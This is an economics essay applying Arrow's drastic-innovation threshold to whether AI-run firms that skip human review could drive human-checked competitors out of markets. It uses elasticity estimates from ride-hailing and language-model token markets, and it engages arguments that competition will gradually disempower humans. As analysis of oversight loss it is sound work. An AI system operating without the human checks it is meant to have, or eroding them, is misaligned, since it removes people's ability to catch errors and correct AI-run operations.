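# Could removing human oversight be a drastic innovation? Arrow's threshold and the cost of human review in AI-run firms

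## What is a drastic innovation, and why apply the idea to human oversight?

In economics, a drastic innovation cuts production cost so much that the innovating firm can ignore its competitors when it sets a price. The price it would charge as a monopolist is no higher than its rivals' cost of making the same product. After a smaller cut, the innovator still earns more than before, but it must price below its rivals' cost or lose its customers to them. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this distinction in 1962, in a chapter on why markets underinvest in research.

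Arrow was thinking of new production methods, but firms that use AI could also cut costs by removing human oversight. They often pay people to read, approve or sign off what the AI systems produce, and they could stop. Several writers on AI risk expect competition to push firms into doing this, and some expect firms that refuse to fall badly behind. How far behind they fall depends largely on the size of the saving, and Arrow's distinction offers one precise way to judge whether it is large enough to have that effect.

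### Unit cost, demand and price

Unit cost is the cost of producing one more unit. In Arrow's model it is constant, so the thousandth unit costs as much as the first. The demand curve shows how many units buyers will take at each price. It slopes downward because buyers take more when the price is lower.

Suppose many firms sell the same product, and each has a unit cost of 100. A firm that charges 110 loses its customers to one that charges 105. Firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 100, below which every sale loses money. The competitive price therefore equals unit cost.

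A monopolist has no rivals to undercut it, but it faces the demand curve of the whole market, so to sell one more unit it must lower the price of every unit. The revenue added by one more unit, which economists call marginal revenue, is therefore smaller than that unit's price. The OpenStax textbook chapter *How a Profit-Maximizing Monopoly Chooses Output and Price* gives the example of a pill maker that can sell four units at 900 each or five at 800. The fifth buyer pays 800, but total revenue rises by only 400, from 3,600 to 4,000. The fifth unit also costs 400 to make, so the firm gains nothing by expanding further and sells five units at 800. In general, a monopolist expands until marginal revenue falls to unit cost, then charges the price buyers will pay for that quantity.

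The monopoly price depends on the monopolist's own cost. When that cost falls, selling more units becomes worthwhile, and the monopolist lowers its price to sell them. Arrow's distinction depends on how far the price falls.

### Arrow's two cases

Arrow (1962) drew the distinction in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* as a step in comparing how much a monopolist and a competitive industry stand to gain from an invention. He supposed a competitive industry in which every firm has unit cost c, and an inventor who finds a method that lowers it to c'. The inventor does not manufacture anything, but licenses the method to the firms for a royalty, r, on each unit they make.

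A firm that takes the licence then has a full unit cost of c' + r, and competition drives the market price to that level. The inventor sets the royalty r, but if c' + r rose above c, the firms would go back to the old method. To find his best royalty, he first works out the price that a monopolist with unit cost c' would charge, which Arrow writes as p'm. The royalty he chooses depends on how p'm compares with c.

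- **p'm is below c.** In Arrow's words the cost reduction is "sufficiently drastic". The old method does not get in the inventor's way, so he sets r = p'm − c'. The market price becomes p'm, and his royalties add up to everything a monopolist with the new method would earn. Buyers gain too, because the price has fallen.
- **p'm is above c.** The inventor would like the market price to be p'm and cannot have it. The best he can do is r = c − c', which hands him the whole saving on every unit. The price stays at c, buyers take the same quantity as before, and they get no benefit from the invention.

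Arrow wrote both conditions as strict inequalities and left out the case where p'm equals c. The omission makes no difference, since the two royalty formulas agree at that point. Sen and Tauman (2018), in *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly*, state the modern convention, which includes this case by calling an innovation drastic if the new monopoly price does not exceed the old unit cost.

In Arrow's own version, no firm leaves the industry, because the old producers buy licences and carry on. His two cases can describe firms driving out other firms only if the innovator keeps the method and sells the product itself. Gilbert (2006) restates the model in that form in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. A rival with the old technology limits the innovator's profit unless the innovation is drastic. Sen and Tauman add that a producer with a drastic innovation can drive every other firm out of the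 market by licensing it to nobody.

A firm that drops human review is an innovator of this second kind, because it uses the cheaper method in its own operations. Arrow also assumed that an inventor can stop others from using the method without paying, which fits a patent much better than a staffing decision.

### A worked example

Suppose buyers demand Q = 150 − P units at price P, and the old producers have a unit cost of 100. Competition holds the price at 100, so buyers take 50 units.

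Now one firm gets its unit cost down to c'. To sell Q units it must charge 150 − Q. When demand is a straight line, marginal revenue falls twice as fast as the price, as OpenStax notes, so here it is 150 − 2Q. Setting this equal to c' gives the monopolist's output, and the demand curve then gives its price:

Q = (150 − c') / 2

P = (150 + c') / 2

The second formula implies that a monopolist in this market passes on only half of any cost reduction. With a unit cost of 100, it would charge 125. Its cost has to fall by 50 to bring that price down by 25, to the rivals' cost of 100.

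The first case is a modest saving, c' = 90. Without competition, the firm would charge the monopoly price of 120, sell 30 units and earn 900. But if it asks 120, any old producer can offer 110 and take its customers. The most it can charge is just under 100, which economists call the limit price. It then sells about 50 units with a margin of almost 10 on each and earns about 500. The old producers may well sell nothing, but they still determine the price because they can come back as soon as the firm asks for more than 100.

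With c' = 40, the monopoly price is 95. The firm sells 55 units with a margin of 55 and earns 3,025. At a price just under 100, it would sell about 50 units with a margin of about 60 and earn roughly 3,000. It therefore charges less than the rivals' cost of 100 because that is more profitable, and it would charge the same 95 if it had no rivals.

The dividing line in this market is c' = 50, and a market with a differently shaped demand curve has its line somewhere else.

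### Human oversight as the cost that disappears

Human oversight here means people reviewing, approving or signing off on work that AI has done. It does not include human labour that produces the output. At an insurer that sends letters to claimants, an employee who writes the letters is doing production labour, while one who reads AI-drafted letters and decides whether they go out is doing oversight. Replacing the letter writer with AI is ordinary automation. The two roles can overlap in practice, since a reviewer who rewrites half of every draft is doing some of both.

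How much a firm spends on oversight depends on how it organises the checking. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that deploy AI, describes software that scores each output and sends only those below a set confidence level to a human reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people "in", "on" and "over" the loop. It recommends keeping a person "in" the loop, deciding each case, for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. Monitoring and broader approval cover the rest. For AI agents, which plan and carry out long chains of actions, it describes human approval of every action as impossible by construction. A firm that runs on agents therefore pays for much less than line-by-line review, so it has less to save by ending oversight.

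An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems do most of the operating work while people mainly set goals and check results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a good image for this, a sandwich: humans define what they want, machines carry it out, and a shrinking layer of humans answers for the outcome. The comparison that matters here is between two firms:

- The **overseen firm** uses AI and pays people to check its work. Its unit cost is c.
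- The **unsupervised entrant** uses the same AI and pays nobody to check. Its unit cost is c'.

The comparison requires both firms to have the same AI. If the entrant also had a better model, part of its advantage would come from the model, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of removing reviewers.

In the numerical example, 100 is everything the overseen firm spends per unit, including computing, premises and reviewers. Reviewers must account for 10 of that if removing them gives the entrant a cost of 90, and for 60 if it gives a cost of 40. This assumes that unreviewed work is as good as reviewed work, which is doubtful. Some of the mistakes a reviewer would have caught lead to refunds and rework for the entrant, and these belong in c'. Others just make the product worse, and then Arrow's model fits less well, because it assumes that both methods yield the same product. Moresi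 and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, study newcomers that sell a cheaper, inferior product, such as disposable cameras alongside regular ones. In the cases they analyse, both products continue to sell.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) treats whether an entity can be run "successfully and competitively" without any human oversight as a question of technical feasibility. That seems right for "successfully", but "competitively" also depends on costs and prices, since an unsupervised entrant that works perfectly well may still save too little to threaten its rivals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that safety frameworks and regulations still require oversight, and where a rule requires human review, the entrant cannot lawfully save money by removing it.

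### The claim under test

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They say all three serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people, and that cheaper or better machine alternatives would gradually remove that dependence. One force they describe is competition between firms. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource allocation. Companies that keep strict human oversight would then probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

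Others have reached much the same view. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, write that replacing human managers with AI will come to seem inevitable because doing otherwise "courts immediate economic disadvantage". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the Production Web scenario, in which automation spreads through a company one department at a time until the company runs without meaningful oversight, and executives who try to restore oversight are at a decisive disadvantage. These are arguments and scenarios, without estimates of how large the disadvantage would be.

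"Uncompetitive" can also mean different things. On a weak reading, the overseen firm has higher costs than a rival that skips the checking. Any saving from skipping it makes this true, and is also enough for the related claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that deploying AI without verification becomes "privately rational" for a firm. On a stronger reading, overseen firms lose their customers and close. Under Arrow's condition, which is stronger still, the unsupervised entrant sets its price as if the overseen firms did not exist. In the example, an entrant with a unit cost of 90 has a real advantage, but the overseen firms still keep its price under 100. If its unit cost is 40, they do not constrain its price.

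The strong version is worth testing for two reasons. First, anyone who knows the two unit costs and the demand curve can work out whether the condition holds. Second, it bears on whether the loss of oversight is reversible, which is a large part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. As long as the saving is not drastic, market incentives preserve human-checked production as a fallback, because an entrant that raises its price above c makes it worthwhile for someone to hire reviewers and start up again. Once the saving is drastic, the entrant's most profitable price is too low to give anyone a reason to do so.

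The test fits the claim imperfectly, because Kulveit and colleagues are concerned largely with speed and the quality of decisions, and only partly with the reviewers' pay. Some of these effects are easy to express as unit costs. If machines stand idle while they wait for an approval, each unit carries a larger share of the machines' cost, and if a human veto blocks a cheaper supplier, the overseen firm pays more for its inputs. But a service that is possible only without human involvement, such as a reply within milliseconds, can't be expressed this way, because the overseen firm cannot supply it at any cost. Kulveit and colleagues also suspect that AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. If they are right, the overseen firm is paying for checks that catch little, and the entrant loses little by dropping them.

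If dropping oversight turned out to be a drastic innovation in some market, that would strongly support the claim there, at least for as long as the entrant could keep the practice to itself. A saving too small to be drastic would be weaker evidence against the claim, because weaker versions of it could still be true. For example, the entrant with a unit cost of 90 can still take all of the overseen firms' customers by charging 99.

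## How large must the saving be?

In the worked example, which used one particular demand curve, the entrant had to save half of the overseen firms' unit cost, c, before its innovation became drastic. Sen and Tauman prove a general rule that requires knowing only how strongly buyers respond to price when it is close to c. Economists measure this response with the market elasticity, η (eta), the percentage by which total purchases fall when the market price rises by 1%.

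If the entrant saves ε on each unit, its innovation is drastic exactly when

ε ≥ c / η

Suppose oversight takes a share s of the overseen firm's unit cost, and the entrant saves all of it. Then ε equals s × c, and dividing both sides by c gives

s ≥ 1 / η

If a 1% price rise cuts purchases by 4%, for example, oversight has to make up at least a quarter of unit cost. When unreviewed mistakes cost the entrant money, only the net saving counts, so that share has to be larger.

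### From the pricing rule to the threshold

Suppose the overseen firms have a unit cost of 100, and an entrant has undercut them by charging just under 100, so it serves the whole market. If it cut its price by another 1%, it would lose about 1 on every unit it already sells, or 100 for every 100 units. The market would buy about η more units for every 100, and each would bring in a margin of about ε. The cut raises profit if η × ε is more than 100, so ε has to be more than 100/η.

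In the worked example, η is 2. An entrant that saves 10 per unit would gain 20 and lose 100 by cutting its price below the limit price, so it stays at the limit price. An entrant that saves 60 would gain 120 and lose 100, so it makes the cut.

This argument covers only a small price cut. Sen and Tauman's proof covers all prices:

1. Let Q(p) be the number of units that buyers take at price p, and let Q'(p) be the slope of that curve, which is negative. The elasticity at price p is η(p) = −p × Q'(p) / Q(p).
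2. Marginal revenue at price p, written in terms of the elasticity, is H(p) = p × (1 − 1/η(p)).
3. Call pM the price that a monopolist with unit cost c − ε would charge. Marginal revenue equals unit cost there, so H(pM) = c − ε.
4. Sen and Tauman assume that η(p) never falls as the price rises. H(p) then rises with the price wherever it is positive, so pM is at or below c exactly when H(pM) is at or below H(c).
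5. Filling in both sides gives c − ε ≤ c × (1 − 1/η(c)), which simplifies to ε ≥ c/η(c).

The rule gives the same result as the earlier example, where buyers take 50 units at a price of 100 and one unit fewer each time the price rises by 1. A 1% price rise there cuts purchases by 2%, so the entrant has to save 100/2 = 50. The rule also holds for any straight-line demand. If demand reaches zero at a price of a, a monopolist with unit cost c' charges (a + c')/2, which is at or below the old unit cost c when the saving, c − c', is at least a − c. The entrant therefore has to save the whole gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the old unit cost. The elasticity at c is η = c/(a − c), so c/η equals the same gap.

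Sen and Tauman's other standard case is a market with the same elasticity, η, at every price. A monopolist there charges η/(η − 1) times its unit cost. If η is 4, the multiple is 4/3, and an entrant whose rivals have a unit cost of 100 must cut its own to 75, because 75 × 4/3 = 100. The saving is 25, a quarter of c, as the rule requires.

### What each oversight share requires

The smaller the share of cost that oversight takes, the more responsive the market has to be.

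| Oversight share of unit cost | Entrant's unit cost if c is 100 | Market elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 20 |
| 10% | 90 | 10 |
| 25% | 75 | 4 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 72% | 28 | about 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | about 1.1 |

The top rows require very elastic demand. With an elasticity of 20, a 1% price cut raises total purchases of the product by about 20%, not counting buyers who switch from one seller to another.

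In a market with an elasticity of 1 or less, no saving is drastic. At exactly 1, the entrant would have to save all of c and produce at zero cost. At 0.5, it would have to save twice what the product costs. When the elasticity is below 1, a price rise of 1% loses the seller less than 1% of its sales, so its revenue goes up and it has fewer units to make. A seller without rivals would therefore raise its price above c however low its own cost was. Only the overseen firms, which can sell at c, keep the entrant from doing so.

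These results depend on all firms selling the same product at constant unit cost, some buyers being willing to pay more than c, and the saving being smaller than c. They depend most on the assumption in step 4 that buyers do not become more responsive as the price falls. Arrow made a similar assumption, that marginal revenue falls steadily as output grows.

The rule can fail when a product has many potential buyers who find it much too expensive today. Suppose 100 companies would each pay up to 200 for a contract review, and 1,000 small traders would each pay up to 60. Overseen firms charge 100. Nobody responds to a small price change around 100, so η is zero there and the rule implies that no saving is drastic. But an entrant with a unit cost of 40 would earn 16,000 by charging the companies 200, and 22,000 by charging everyone 60. Its monopoly price is therefore 60, which is below 100,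 so its innovation is drastic. The entrant still needs a large saving, at least 54 out of 100. AI services may well have such hidden demand, and an elasticity estimated from small price changes would not reflect it.

### Which elasticity counts

Demand is far more elastic for a single firm among many than for the market as a whole. If one of a hundred overseen firms charges 99 while the rest charge 100, its sales could multiply, mostly because it takes customers from the others. Putting a firm-level elasticity of 50 into the rule would therefore make a saving of 2% look drastic.

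By the time the entrant charges 99, it has already taken every customer it can from the overseen firms, so those customers should not be counted again at lower prices. If it cuts its price to 95 or 90, the extra sales have to come from people who were not buying from any of these firms at 100. Only the market elasticity measures how many of them there are.

The result therefore depends on what counts as the market. For this test, the market is everything that overseen firms sell at unit cost c and that buyers treat as the same product as the entrant's. All other products are outside the market and affect the result through η. If buyers have good alternatives outside the market, a price cut draws in many buyers who were using those alternatives, and η is high.

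Defining a market more narrowly usually raises its elasticity for this reason. A common formula in economics shows by how much:

η = k × η_all + (1 − k) × σ

Here the market is one segment of a broader category and accounts for a share k of spending on it. The elasticity of the category as a whole is η_all. The elasticity of substitution is σ, which the formula assumes is constant. If the segment becomes 1% cheaper relative to the category's other products, its sales rise by σ percent relative to theirs.

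Suppose ride-hailing makes up 10% of spending on local travel, local travel as a whole has an elasticity of 0.6, and σ is 3. Ride-hailing then has an elasticity of 0.06 + 2.7, or about 2.8, and a saving of 36% would be drastic. No saving would be drastic for local travel as a whole.

The higher elasticity applies only while the prices of the other products stay the same. If bus and taxi companies also ran on AI and dropped their human checks at the same time, relative prices would hardly change. Ride-hailing would then gain few passengers from them, and the relevant elasticity would again be close to 0.6. Anyone arguing that competition will remove oversight across a whole economy therefore has to use the lower elasticities of broad categories.

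### Estimates for ride-hailing

Ride-hailing is a useful market to study because self-driving taxi fleets already sell in it and economists have had unusually good data on its prices. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?* (Castillo 2020; final version in *Econometrica*, 2025) studied Uber in central Houston in March and April 2017. Uber was the only ride-hailing platform in the city then, so its riders' responses come close to those of the whole ride-hailing market. Its software raised prices when drivers were scarce and rounded the increase. Castillo used the small differences created by rounding to separate the effect of price from the effect of a busy evening. Riders were very inelastic in the short run, meaning that they barely responded to price. Their long-run responses, which Castillo estimated from experiments Uber had run, were stronger, but the elasticity was still below 1.

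On these figures, no saving in Houston's ride-hailing market could have been drastic. Yet a profit-maximising monopolist would raise its price until demand became elastic, and Uber had not done so. Castillo explains that Uber seeks long-run profit, and so considers the welfare of riders and drivers when it sets prices. An AI-run firm might do the same. It would then charge less than Arrow's monopoly price, and could undercut overseen firms by more than the test predicts.

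Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, also found inelastic demand for UberX, Uber's standard service, in cities where competing services gave riders fairly close substitutes. They had almost 50 million observations from four large American cities in 2015 and, like Castillo, used sudden jumps in Uber's surge prices. Demand for one firm's service is normally at least as elastic as demand in its whole market, so demand for ride-hailing as a whole should have been inelastic too. But a surge price reaches people who have already opened the app and want to leave, and they probably respond less to it than they would to a permanent price change.

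Christensen and Osman (2023), in *The Demand for Mobility*, tested a longer-lasting price change and found a much larger response. They randomly assigned 1,373 Uber riders in Cairo to pay the normal price, 25% less or 50% less for three months. The 25% discount more than doubled Uber use, and the 50% discount more than quadrupled it. If the elasticity is the same at every price, a doubling after a 25% cut implies an elasticity of about 2.4, and a quadrupling after a 50% cut implies 2.

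If these were market elasticities, a saving somewhere between 42% and 50% would be drastic, but they are probably too high. Only the participants' Uber prices changed, while the rival service Careem and every other form of transport cost the same as before. Some of the extra Uber trips would have replaced Careem trips, and a market elasticity should not count those. Under the larger discount, the participants' travel by all means of transport grew by 49%, far less than their use of Uber.

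Christensen and Osman cite predictions that self-driving technology could cut the cost of ride-hailing by 40–80%. Much of that saving would presumably come from replacing the driver, which is ordinary automation. At an elasticity of 2, a 40% saving would not be drastic. Removing human supervision from cars that already drive themselves could therefore be drastic only if supervision made up more than 40% of the cost of a ride.

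Demand can also vary widely within one city. In *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, a review of the research, Hall (2026) reports that demand is highly inelastic in neighbourhoods with poor public transport and low car ownership, and more elastic where people have alternatives. The same saving might therefore be drastic in one district but not in another. Hall also notes that rides with Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, cost 31–41% more than comparable rides with Uber or Lyft. If passengers willingly pay that premium, they do not regard the two as the same product, and an assumption of Arrow's model does not hold.

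### Estimates for language-model tokens

AI developers charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how demand for tokens responds to price on OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of competing models. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so comparing these hosts on the same day holds the model's quality fixed. In this comparison, a 1% higher price was associated with 1.11% fewer tokens.

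A market-wide elasticity of 1.11 would require a saving of 90% of unit cost. But the 1.11 estimate covers only one host's version of one model, and it includes customers who moved to another host. Demirer and colleagues say the market-wide figure is substantially smaller. The 1.11 estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be below 1. Part of the response may not come from buyers, because OpenRouter's software uses price to help choose a host for customers who have not picked one.

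Demirer and colleagues were interested in the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it in total. They show that in a competitive market with constant unit cost, this happens only if η is above 1. A saving can be drastic only under the same condition, so the debate over whether cheaper AI will increase total spending on AI also bears on whether Arrow's first case is possible in that market. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against the paradox in the short run.

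Lisk (2026) also used weekly OpenRouter data and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 for what he calls composite products. This estimate already includes switching between products, so the elasticity of the market as a whole should be lower. Lisk also found that customers substitute mainly within two groups, open-source models and proprietary ones. A price change had about 15 times as much effect on demand for another product in the same group as on demand for one in the other group. Treating open-source models as a separate market would therefore give a higher elasticity only to the extent that buyers switch from proprietary models, and few seem to do so.

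*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a higher elasticity, 1.42, which would put the threshold at about 70%. That elasticity comes from a simulation of a 50% price cut, so it reflects the model's assumptions about buyers and is not evidence of how real buyers behave.

All the OpenRouter estimates are for the short run, but the saving from dropping oversight would last. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms take time to decide whether and how much to use AI, so a price that falls year after year could increase use much more than a daily fluctuation does. The price of models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, and token use grew enormously. We can't calculate an elasticity from those two facts, because models also became far more capable, and the average price customers paid per token hardly changed as many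 of them moved to better models. Still, the daily data can't rule out a long-run elasticity above 1.

### When the buyer is a business

Many AI-run firms would sell to other businesses. A business buys freight or legal advice to make something else, so its demand depends on its own customers. Economists call this derived demand, and it is often weak.

Suppose freight makes up 5% of a furniture maker's costs, and its price falls by 20%. The cost of a table then falls by 1%. If competition leads the firm to pass this saving on to customers, and the elasticity of demand for furniture is 3, the firm sells 3% more tables and needs 3% more freight. The 20% price cut has increased freight purchases by only 3%, so the elasticity of demand for freight is 0.15. No saving in freight could be drastic in this case, even though demand for furniture is quite responsive to price.

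The furniture maker may also be able to substitute freight for other inputs, for instance by closing a regional warehouse and shipping each order from the factory. The earlier formula covers this case if k is the input's share of the buyer's costs, η_all is the elasticity of demand for the buyer's product, and σ measures how easily the buyer can replace other inputs with this one. For freight to reach an elasticity of 2, σ would have to be about 1.95. When an input is a small part of the buyer's costs, nearly all of its elasticity has to come from substitution.

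Tokens, for example, are probably a very small part of the cost of providing legal advice. Demirer and colleagues report that OpenRouter customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal uses in November and December 2025. Cheaper tokens would therefore not bring a law firm many more clients, but they could still lead the firm to use AI for work its staff now do by hand, which would count as substitution.

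The same reasoning roughly suggests what to expect in some other markets where AI firms sell, but it cannot replace measured elasticities.

Translation probably contains both kinds of demand. A manufacturer that must supply a manual in the language of each country where it sells will not order a second copy because the price has fallen. But an online shop might translate thousands of product descriptions or customer reviews that it now leaves in one language. Legal services are similar. A company that has been sued needs a defence at almost any price, while a tenant or small trader may now sign a contract without advice because advice costs too much. In both markets, elasticity could be low around today's price, while a much lower price could bring in many new buyers, as in the contract review example.

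Demand for freight as a whole probably has low elasticity, for the reasons in the furniture example. Demand for road freight on a route with good rail service could be much more elastic, as long as the railway kept its prices the same.

Software doesn't fit the model well. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to produce, and code review is a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many copies the firm sells, so dropping the reviewers would hardly change the unit cost of a copy. The test makes more sense for custom software, where each project is a unit and includes its own review. Buyers of custom software may respond strongly to price, because many could commission programs for tasks they now do with spreadsheets or by hand.

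In health care, patients often do not pay the provider's price. If an insurer charges them a fixed fee for each visit, they have no reason to come more often when the provider lowers its price. The insurer may send patients to the cheaper provider, but the market elasticity excludes patients who only move between firms. Patients who pay for themselves could respond more, especially to lower prices for minor services that they would otherwise do without.

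### Markets that could pass

A saving can be drastic only in a market where demand responds more than proportionally to price. The best candidates are markets where a lower price would bring in many people who now go without, such as simple legal documents or bulk translation, and markets with close substitutes whose prices don't change. Oversight must also make up a large share of unit cost. That share would have to be at least half even at an elasticity of 2, which is about what the Cairo experiment implies without adjusting for riders who switched from Careem.

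For the saving to be drastic, the elasticity of demand must be at least 20 if oversight is 5% of cost, or 10 if it is 10%. None of the estimates for ride-hailing or tokens comes near these figures. Demand in a very narrowly defined market could be that elastic if buyers saw some product outside it as almost identical. A 1% cut in the entrant's price would then attract many of that product's customers, and the saving would be drastic by the formula. But the entrant would keep its price low mainly because it would otherwise lose customers to the makers of that product. It could ignore the overseen firms in its own market but would still have competitors outside it, some of which might well pay people to check their work.

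## What does a firm save when it drops human review?

Applying the rule to a real firm requires an oversight share, and firms do not publish one. An outsider has to build it up from the cost of a single unit, which for a firm that runs on AI has three parts:

c = m + h + o

Machine cost, m, covers computing, model fees and software. The cost of human oversight is h, and all other costs, including materials, premises, equipment and sales, are o. The oversight share, s, is h divided by total unit cost, c. An entrant that drops oversight and changes nothing else has a unit cost of m + o.

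If a unit costs $10, with $2 for the machine, $3 for review and $5 for everything else, the oversight share is 30%. An entrant that drops review has a unit cost of $7, and its saving is drastic if the market elasticity is at least 3.3. This assumes that the whole $3 is oversight and that unreviewed errors cost the entrant nothing.

### What belongs in the $3

Suppose the firm keeps the books of small companies. AI software assigns each invoice to an account, and a clerk provides oversight by checking the result. The software also rejects some invoices, perhaps because they are handwritten, and another clerk enters those manually. That work is production labour, even though only the AI's limits make it necessary. An entrant that stops checking still has to enter the rejected invoices or turn those customers away, so it saves nothing on manual entry.

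Correcting errors is harder to classify. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the cost of looking for errors separately from the cost of redoing faulty work. Looking costs little at first, when the mistakes are obvious, and more when it requires recomputing a result or consulting an expert. An entrant that never looks avoids both costs but delivers the faulty work.

Time records often combine the time spent checking a draft with the time spent correcting it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors, in which mistakes in AI-drafted replies could cost the doctors time. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns consultations into notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. A doctor who spends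 four minutes on a draft may have spent one minute reading it and three rewriting it. If a firm records all four minutes as oversight, it will double-count the avoided rewriting if it also includes it in the cost of errors.

The $3 is also an average over all units, including any unreviewed ones. A firm that spends $6 on each review and reviews half its output has the same h as one that spends $3 on every unit. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI tools in regulated firms, estimates that all of a tool's output needs review if the tool gives no confidence signal, because reviewers have no basis for skipping any of it. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share needing review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. If the firm in the example could cut review to the same share at no extra cost, it would spend about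 $1.47 per unit on review, and the oversight share would fall to 17%. The entrant would then need a market elasticity of 5.8.

The AI's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. Presumably it was easier to tell which of the second system's answers needed checking.

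The price of each review also depends on the field. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that software errors surface quickly and programs can check much of the output, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner's judgement.

### Compliance staff and waiting for approval

Some oversight spending doesn't grow with output. A compliance officer who writes the review policy and deals with the regulator earns the same salary whether the firm sells 50,000 units or 100,000. That salary doesn't enter Arrow's price condition, because fixed costs don't affect a firm's most profitable price.

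Fixed compliance costs do affect which firms stay open. Suppose compliance staff cost $200,000 a year on top of the $10 unit cost. An overseen firm that sells 100,000 units has to charge $12 to break even. If an entrant pushes the price down to $11, the overseen firm will keep selling for a while because each sale still brings in more than the unit cost. But it loses $100,000 a year and will eventually close. Nobody would open a new overseen firm of that size unless they expected a price of at least $12. Fixed compliance costs can therefore drive overseen firms out of a market even if the saving per unit is well short of drastic.

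If a firm would have to hire more reviewers to double its output, their pay belongs in unit cost, even though salaries can look like a fixed cost.

Equipment that stands idle until somebody approves the next step also adds to unit cost. If idle time accounts for $1 of the $5 in other costs, that dollar counts as a cost of oversight. Oversight's share of unit cost then rises from 30% to 40%, and the elasticity needed falls to 2.5. Waiting adds almost nothing if the AI system starts another job while a manager reads its proposal. Interest on the money tied up in unfinished work is usually trivial too. At 10% a year, a two-day delay on a $10 unit costs about half a cent.

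### A share of which total?

The share to use in the rule is review's share of the overseen firms' whole unit cost, because that cost limits the entrant's price. Review accounts for $3 of the $10, or 30%, which gives a required elasticity of 3.3. Review is also 60% of the cost of running the AI, since the machine costs only $2, but using 60% in the rule would wrongly lower the required elasticity to 1.7.

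Published figures on review time can also be mistaken for shares of unit cost. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reworks the results of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, so review takes 27% as long as doing the task. If the expert can use every AI draft, review is 100% of the human time. Graders preferred the draft by GPT-5, a 2025 model, to the expert's own work in 39% of cases. If the expert redoes all the others from scratch, review is about 31% of the human time. All three percentages are based on the same 109 minutes, and none is a share of unit cost, because they leave out computing, premises and the firm's other costs.

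The total also depends on what the firm sells. If a company sells claims processing to insurers, $3 of review is 30% of the $10 it costs to process a claim. An insurer that processes its own claims sells policies instead. If each policy costs it $100, mostly to pay claims, and leads to one claim on average, the same $3 is 3% of unit cost. The insurer's saving would be drastic only if the market elasticity for policies were at least 33.

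### Netting off the errors

Let q be the share of the AI's outputs that contain an error, and d the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct. L is the firm's own loss when an error gets through. The net saving per unit is then

h − q × d × L

The product q × d appears because dropping review changes the outcome only when the AI makes an error that a reviewer would have caught. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses the same structure to model people who work with an AI assistant.

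Suppose q is 2%, d is 60% and L is $100. In 1,000 units the AI makes 20 errors. The overseen firm's reviewers catch 12, and the other 8 reach customers. Those 8 cost both firms the same and are already included in the $5 of other costs. The entrant also lets through the 12 that reviewers would have caught, which costs it $1,200. It saves $3,000 on review, so its net saving is $1,800, or $1.80 per unit. Its unit cost is $8.20, and the elasticity needed rises from 3.3 to 5.6.

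Strictly, L should be the loss from an error minus what the overseen firm would have spent correcting it. If an error costs $120 once it reaches a customer and $20 to fix beforehand, L is $100.

The result is very sensitive to L:

| Loss per error (L) | Net saving per unit | Entrant's unit cost | Market elasticity needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.00 | $7.00 | 3.3 |
| $50 | $2.40 | $7.60 | 4.2 |
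| $100 | $1.80 | $8.20 | 5.6 |
| $200 | $0.60 | $9.40 | 16.7 |
| $250 | $0 | $10.00 | no saving |
| $300 | −$0.60 | $10.60 | no saving |

The break-even loss is h / (q × d), or $250 here. Lijo calculates a similar break-even in minutes for an experiment in which one AI model checked financial briefs drafted by another. He planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When he told the reviewing model that only 3% were wrong, it checked much less, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, none did. The lighter checking saved 21 minutes per brief by his estimate, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong figure took less than about 95 minutes to correct. He had told the model it would take ten hours. Since the reviewer was an AI, the experiment provides little evidence about human reviewers, but the same calculation would apply to them.

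### When review pays for itself

If an error costs the firm more than $250, review saves more than it costs. An entrant that drops review then has a higher unit cost than firms that keep it, so Arrow's test doesn't apply.

A firm that cared only about profit would already have compared the cost of its reviewers with the losses they prevent, and let them go if they weren't worth their pay. This is a problem for the claim that competition will remove oversight, because an entrant can gain by dropping review only where overseen firms check more than their own profits justify. Firms may check that much because the law requires it or because managers care about people outside the firm. Customers might also pay more for reviewed work, though a model with identical products cannot represent that.

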